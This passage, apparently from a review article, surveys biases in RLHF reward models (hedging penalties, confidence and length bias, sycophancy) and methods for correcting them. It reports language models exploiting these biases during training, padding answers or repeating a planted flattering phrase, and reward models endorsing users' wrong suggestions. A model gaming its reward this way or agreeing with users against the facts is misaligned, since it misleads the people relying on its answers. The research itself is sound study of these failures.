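The hedge was unrelated to accuracy in this test, because the researchers added it to both right and wrong answers. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer and 98.6% of the time on those it could not, so its preference barely depended on whether it could answer the question. However, the test used only one wording of the hedge. The hedge also made answers seven words longer, so a preference for shorter answers could account for a little of the penalty.

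### Hedges in the training data

*Relying on the Unreliable* had already examined, in 2024, the same OpenAssistant model that Fein and colleagues tested. The researchers gave the model questions about the capitals of various countries and had it score only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores of two answers to one prompt differed by as much as the plain and hedged averages, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that people choose the higher-scoring answer 99.7% of the time.

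Human raters in the model's four training datasets penalized hedging far less than the model did. Hedged texts were also rare in those datasets, so the model had few examples showing when a hedge is appropriate. The model also scored emphatic openings well below plain ones. In the training data, emphatic phrases were slightly more common in losing texts (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%).

The link between this model's training data and its rewards is therefore fairly direct, although nobody retrained it on data without the skew. The newer models learned from other data, so these four datasets can't explain their larger penalties. That other data may have a similar skew, but no one has measured it.

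The penalty matters because readers treat a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports an experiment in which 25 people played a trivia game about obscure capitals. They saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer and chose whether to accept it or look it up later. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

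Overconfidence also did lasting harm. In another version of the game, with 50 rounds and feedback after each, the system gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and otherwise matched its wording to its accuracy. Players made the right choice in 86% of the well-matched rounds, compared with 98% when the five mismatches were hedged correct answers instead.

### Stated confidence as a number

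*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, with the 0-to-10 scale explained in the prompt. When two answers were identical except for this line, the models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, whether the answer was labeled chosen or rejected in RewardBench. The models also picked rejected answers much more often when those answers had a high confidence score and the chosen ones had a low score.

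The researchers tried two corrections. The first fine-tunes the reward model on copies of answers with random confidence numbers. It learns to score a winning answer higher when the stated confidence is high, and a losing answer higher when it is low. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the answer, and then computes

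reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence line, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average is 2, an answer that scores 3 receives 3.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 2.4 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 1 receives 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.6 with a confidence of 0.2. High confidence raises the reward only when the answer scores above the running average.

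Both corrections lowered the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the first correction cut the error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy from 74.3% to 77.0%, compared with PPO using the same prompts and the uncorrected reward model. Scores on general chat benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

Neither method uses correct answers, which saves the work of collecting them but also limits the methods. Both treat an answer that wins a comparison or gets a high score as one that deserves confidence. If an answer won because it was long or sounded authoritative, the correction teaches the model to be confident in it.

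Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary PPO made models less well calibrated than the SFT models they started from, but their results only partly support this. With Llama 3 8B, PPO reduced the calibration error in nine of 12 comparisons, probably because it also made the answers more accurate. The reward models clearly preferred high confidence scores, but the effect of this preference on the trained models depended on the model and the task.

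### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues' own remedy needs no retraining. It edits the reward model's hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model computes from a prompt and an answer, before a final layer turns that list into a score.

1. Collect pairs that differ only in the unwanted feature. For length, these are verbose and concise correct solutions to the same math problems. For hedging, they are hedged and direct versions of the same answers.
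2. Run all of them through the reward model and record each hidden state h.
3. Average the hidden states of the verbose answers, average those of the concise ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p, called a difference-of-means probe.
4. For any new answer, measure how far its hidden state extends along p, and subtract that part before the final layer computes the score.

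The last step, called null-space projection or nulling, is

h_new = h − α × (p · h) × p

The term p · h is the hidden state's component along p, and α sets how much of it to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the first of which tracks verbosity, and the score is half the first number plus the second. A verbose answer with the state (3, 2) scores 3.5, and an equally good concise one with the state (1, 2) scores 2.5. Nulling sets the first number to zero, so both answers score 2. If the final layer had subtracted half the first number instead, nulling would have removed a penalty for verbosity. The same technique can therefore correct both DeBERTa's bias toward long answers and the newer models' bias against them.

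| Reward model | Length gap before (points) | Length gap after | Hedging penalty before (points) | Hedging penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The length gap shrank in all five models, though the reduction for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. After nulling, DeBERTa lost both its length bias and its apparent skill at picking correct solutions. It chose the correct solution 45.8% of the time when that solution was concise and 46.6% when it was verbose, so length had been its only useful signal in this test.

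After nulling, the models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could answer, but generally preferred hedged ones on questions they got wrong. Removing the blanket penalty on hedging apparently left a weaker preference that depends on the model's own knowledge, which is better than neutrality.

The nulling strength matters when the direction also contains useful information. Fein and colleagues used a variant of Leng and colleagues' test in which answers ended with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. They measured the correlation between the label that a reward model preferred and whether the model could answer the question. Full nulling raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength,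 α, for each reward model.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers nulled several biases at once. They count this as no meaningful loss, using a margin of five points. That margin is generous, since only about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

Nulling the length direction brought modest practical gains. With best-of-64 sampling on GSM8K, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and almost all of the increase came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected reward model's choices was above 50% for four of the five models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI's. The researchers had to build new probes from AlpacaEval answers for this test, so a length direction found in math solutions may not suit other kinds of request. On RewardBench 2, the math probe strengthened the AllenAI model's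 overall correlation between length and reward, from 0.37 to 0.44, because it removed a length penalty from a model that already scored longer answers higher on average.

Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so their results don't show how nulling would affect a model's answers after reinforcement learning.

### Biases that resisted

Nulling also reduced some reward models' preference for answers in a particular position in a list, but it failed on two other biases, one of which was agreement with the user. The researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer. The models then endorsed the wrong answer 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

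Nulling a probe for agreement often made models give in to wrong suggestions less, but it also made them agree less with users who were right. On MMLU, AllenAI's model gave in to wrong suggestions 50.0% of the time before nulling and 36.2% after. When the model was wrong and the user was right, it accepted the correction 82.6% of the time before nulling and 37.2% after. A simple classifier on the hidden states could hardly distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, which may explain why removing the shared direction reduced both. By contrast, a classifier separated verbose from concise answers in AllenAI's model almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), and after a single direction was removed, it did no better than chance.

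The other resistant bias was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers calculated how probable a text was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest was 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, so averaging their scores would not remove this preference.

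## Methods for removing length from the reward

Length is the easiest of these biases to target because a program can measure it without judging the answer. Balancing the training comparisons, as Singhal and colleagues did, had mixed results, so many researchers leave the data alone and change how the reward is calculated. Their methods treat a reward as the sum of two parts:

reward = part explained by length + everything else

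These methods try to estimate the part of the reward that comes from length and remove it. Some do this during reward model training, some during DPO, and others after training.

### Separating length inside the reward model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two networks together. The main one had seven billion parameters, and the other, which was meant to learn only the length bias, had 560 million. The small network had a higher learning rate, because small models that learn quickly tend to pick up simple patterns. The researchers also added random noise to its input, which blurs the meaning of a text but leaves its length unchanged. Training combined the two outputs:

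combined score ∝ main network's score × small network's score

This technique is called a product of experts. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 70% of the time. If the small network gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being chosen and the main network gives it 50%, the product, rescaled so that the two answers' chances add up to 100%, is also 70%. This matches the raters, so training does not push the main network to prefer longer answers. Shen and colleagues then dropped the small network and ran PPO with the main network's score alone.

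In one test, the SFT model's answers averaged 513 characters. Ordinary PPO raised this to 689 and PPO with the new reward to 586, so the new reward prevented a little over half of the growth. The paper gives no unit for these lengths, but they cannot be tokens because answers were capped at 512 tokens. Human raters preferred the answers from PPO with the new reward to those from ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, although they judged only a limited number of samples.

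This method does not specify length as the bias to remove, so the small network learns whichever features are easiest to learn, which may include real signs of quality. It did learn to reward length, since PPO using its score alone produced answers of 684 characters. But the main network kept part of the bias. With the Llama model, the correlation between its reward and length was 0.22, compared with 0.28 for an ordinary reward model.

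In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured length directly. They gave the reward model two output heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). The sum of the two scores has to predict the raters' choices, and training also tries to minimize

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

This pushes the first correlation toward 0 and the second toward 1. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so they draw on different parts of the hidden state. Only the quality head provides the reward in reinforcement learning.

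The researchers trained ODIN on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant. The quality head's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with length. The head was 69.2% accurate on held-out comparisons, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model, which is a small drop given that the longer answer had won 66% of those comparisons.

A correlation near zero did not remove the preference for longer answers, however. ODIN was right in 82.4% of comparisons where the longer answer was the recorded winner, but in only 45.4% of those where the shorter one was. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. These figures imply that the ordinary model chose the longer answer in about 78% of comparisons and ODIN in about 73%, while people did so in 66%. One likely reason is that training computes the correlation over answers to many prompts, so it can be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same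 prompt usually scores higher.

To compare the resulting language models, the researchers plotted GPT-4's judgments against average answer length for many training runs and took the best result at each length. ODIN had better results at every length above 210 tokens, even though the competing runs had more tuning and could use an explicit length penalty. Eight college students also compared answers from models with similar average lengths and preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested.

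### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead subtracted α times the answer's length from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. The result is the usual DPO loss with one extra term:

log-odds of the recorded choice = Δ + α × (winner's length − loser's length)

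Here Δ is the difference between the rewards that DPO computes from the language model, and training pushes the log-odds up. At the start of training, Δ is 0. Suppose α is 0.01. If the winner is 50 tokens longer, the log-odds are 0.5, a probability of 62%. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the probability is 38%. The size of each update depends on how far the probability is from 100%, so the comparison won by the shorter answer has about 1.6 times as much influence. When the longer answer wins, its length already explains part of the win, so the model learns less from that comparison.

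Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 study. In the dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as either, while models trained with the length term produced answers much closer in length to the SFT model's.

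The length term did not significantly change how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the recorded winners. But at the same average answer length, models trained with the term had win rates almost 20% higher on the dialogues and almost 15% higher on the summaries than models trained with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short, but only with a large β that holds the model close to the SFT model.

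During training, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass over the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and then stopped improving. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily for two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO learns the easy preference for length at the expense of more complex ones.

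They also found that the DPO model's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training comparisons. On answers that the model itself wrote, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. A developer who checks a reward only on preference data could therefore miss a bias that appears once the model starts writing longer answers.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rewrites the likelihoods in the DPO loss to separate the preference for verbosity from other preferences. It reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

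### Correcting the scores after training

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, describe a method of this kind that Huang, Qiu and colleagues proposed in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024). It estimates the effect of length by fitting a straight line through the scores of answers with similar lengths. In its simplest form, the idea amounts to comparing each answer with the average for its length:

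corrected score = score − typical score at that length

Suppose answer A has 400 tokens and a score of 2.1, and answer B has 150 tokens and a score of 1.6. Answers of about 400 tokens typically score 1.9, and those of about 150 tokens score 1.2. Subtracting these typical scores leaves 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so B now ranks higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's chance of beating B falls from 62% to 45%.

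The correction needs only a pool of answers scored by the reward model, with no labels or retraining, so it would work even for a model whose internals are inaccessible. The choice of pool matters because scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. If prompts that call for long answers tend to receive higher scores, the fitted length effect will include that difference.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

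A simple length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token, which assumes that reward rises with length at a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by training an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts the reward model's score from answer length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it fell slightly.

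A constant per-token penalty can overcorrect for length in long answers if the effect of length on the reward levels off. For example, if each token adds 0.01 to the reward up to 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, a 300-token answer gains 1.0 from its length. A penalty of 0.01 per token would subtract 3.0, three times what the answer gained.

The full method, FiMi-RM, retrains the reward model with a penalty on the correlation between its score and the fitted curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so that the curve follows the bias as it changes. Zhao and colleagues trained four reward models on 30,000 HH-RLHF comparisons and used them for best-of-8 sampling and to relabel data for DPO. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for Qwen2.5-7B against its SFT model, and lengths in characters.

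| Reward model | Best-of-8, controlled | Best-of-8, length | DPO, raw | DPO, controlled | DPO, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 | 638 | 61.7 | 58.6 | 1,089 |
| Length penalty | 69.2 | 620 | 62.9 | 57.7 | 980 |
| ODIN | 71.4 | 512 | 63.2 | 58.9 | 1,044 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6 | 543 | 67.3 | 62.2 | 757 |

The length-controlled win rate favors methods that shorten answers without making them worse, so it suits all three corrections. The raw DPO win rates are stronger evidence, because FiMi-RM's answers were about 30% shorter than the ordinary model's and GPT-4 still preferred them more often, although it tends to favor longer text. The gap between FiMi-RM and ODIN in best-of-8 sampling is only about one point on 805 instructions, which could be noise.

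Even a curve may not be enough, because a score can have zero correlation with a feature and still depend on it. If the reward rises with length up to 200 tokens and falls afterwards, the two halves can cancel out. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore tried to make the reward independent of length. They sorted answers into bins by length and added a penalty to the reward model's usual loss:

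loss = ranking loss + λ × Σ MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in another)

The sum covers all pairs of bins. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The idea comes from causal inference, where an ideal reward would stay the same if only an answer's length changed. Wang and colleagues point out that every such reward passes their independence test, but that passing the test does not guarantee this property.

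The method has two versions. The unconditional version compares all answers across bins. The conditional version compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers, so longer answers can still score higher on average if they won more often. With both versions, language models trained with PPO achieved better combinations of win rate and length than models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. A larger λ also moved shorter answers up the reward model's rankings.

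The same penalty works for features other than length. In one experiment, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the winning answers. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of test prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

### Editing several biases at once

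Developers usually have to decide in advance which bias to remove. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, built a method that chooses among several, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. It changes only the reward model's final layer, a list of weights w that turns the hidden state into a score. For an attribute a, such as length, the new weights are

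w_new = w − λ × (w · C_a) / (C_a · C_a) × C_a

C_a is the direction in which the hidden state tends to move when the attribute increases, and λ sets the strength of the edit. (The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) With the same direction and strength, this gives exactly the same scores as the nulling that Fein and colleagues used, because removing a direction from the hidden state is equivalent to removing it from the weights applied to that state. BiasReducer introduces a new way to find the directions, set the strengths and decide which edits to use.

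1. It trains an encoder on the differences between the hidden states of winning and losing answers, with one coordinate reserved for each attribute. The length coordinate, for example, has to follow differences in word count and respond correctly when a researcher lengthens or shortens an answer.
2. It calculates C_a from the covariance between this coordinate and the hidden state.
3. It picks the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a fixed limit.
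4. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how closely the reward follows them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the highest-ranked edits.

The last step uses no labels from the new dataset. In 97% of trials, 200 examples were enough to select the same edits as the full data.

The researchers tested five reward models on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench and two other comparison sets that expose bias. The table gives average accuracy in percent. RRM is an earlier method that fine-tunes the reward model on augmented data.

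| Benchmark | Original | RRM | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict is the largest but the least informative. The researchers built this set from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voters' choice, so the original models did worse than chance, and a coin flip would have improved on them by almost as much. The 8.3-point gain on RM-Bench is better evidence because the models ended well above 50%, but a shift toward plain answers would also raise that score. The limit on lost accuracy in step 3 partly guards against this.

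Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two small language models with GRPO, once with the original version of one of the reward models and once with the edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the answers from 1 to 10. With Qwen3-4B, training on the original reward model lengthened the answers from 274 to 331 words and raised their quality only from 4.24 to 4.29. Training on the edited one produced answers of 285 words with a quality of 4.53. With Llama-3.2-3B, both versions led to the same quality, about 4.0, but the edited one led to shorter answers (291 words, compared with 318) and less sycophancy.

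### Prompts that call for long answers

The main objection to all these methods is that readers sometimes need a long answer. If a user asks for a thousand-word essay, a 950-word answer should score higher than a 200-word one, partly because of its length. Calibration compares the 950-word answer only with other texts of about the same length, so its reward doesn't reflect that it met the request.

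Removing length from the reward can make a reward model less accurate on comparisons that the longer answer won. In the experiment by Bu and colleagues mentioned earlier, balancing the training data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where the longer answer won. Zhao and colleagues also split their test results by whether the longer answer won, and the table gives their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column uses these figures to estimate how often each reward model chose the longer answer, whether or not that choice was correct. People had preferred the longer answer in about 58% of the comparisons.

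| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

FiMi-RM lost seven points of accuracy where people preferred the longer answer and gained almost nine where they preferred the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss is not a real decline, since a model that always picked the longer answer would be 100% right in the first group without understanding anything. The last column supports them, as the ordinary model chose the longer answer more often than people did, while FiMi-RM chose it about as often. With Gemma2-9B, however, the same calculation gives 69% for the ordinary model and 54% for FiMi-RM,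 which may be a slight overcorrection.

The raters' overall rate is still a crude target. The raters may have favored some padded answers, so the right rate could be lower than 58%. A model could also choose longer answers at the right rate but for the wrong prompts.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that the correct correlation between length and human preference is zero. They note that people often favor more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. But their training penalizes any correlation between the reward and the fitted length curve, so the ranking loss has to preserve any legitimate link.

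According to Zhao and colleagues, Bu and colleagues' own solution in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) adds a component that analyzes the prompt and reweights the reward to suit it. This is the most direct response to the objection, because the other methods mostly apply one rule to every prompt. BiasReducer adapts to a dataset, but a dataset can contain requests for both essays and one-line answers.

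### What the methods need

The methods also differ in their practical requirements.

| Method | When it acts | Preference labels | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Reward model training | Yes | Full |
| ODIN | Reward model training | Yes | Full |
| FiMi-RM | Reward model training | Yes | Full |
| Causal regularization | Reward model training | Yes | Full |
| Length term in DPO | Language model training | Yes | Full |
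| Calibration | After training | No | Scores only |
| BiasReducer | After training | Only to build the edits | Hidden states and final layer |

Calibration takes the least work for a developer who uses someone else's reward model. The DPO term takes almost no work to add for a team that already uses DPO, but the team has to tune its setting α. ODIN adds no new settings to reinforcement learning, and the paper presents this as an advantage over length penalties.

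The evidence doesn't allow a reliable ranking of the methods. Shen and colleagues and ODIN's designers used human raters, but with few raters or few samples, while Park, Zhao, Wang and their colleagues relied on GPT-4 or other automatic measures. The methods were also compared against different baselines, from SFT models to the recorded winners in a dataset. Zhao and colleagues compared three corrections under the same conditions, but one was their own. In their DPO test, ODIN shortened answers by only 4% relative to the ordinary reward model, much less than its designers' experiments would suggest.

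Most of these tests measured only length and overall quality, so they can't show whether a language model that is no longer rewarded for length has started exploiting another feature. Liu, Miao and colleagues also tracked sycophancy, which fell along with length, but their edits could target sycophancy directly.
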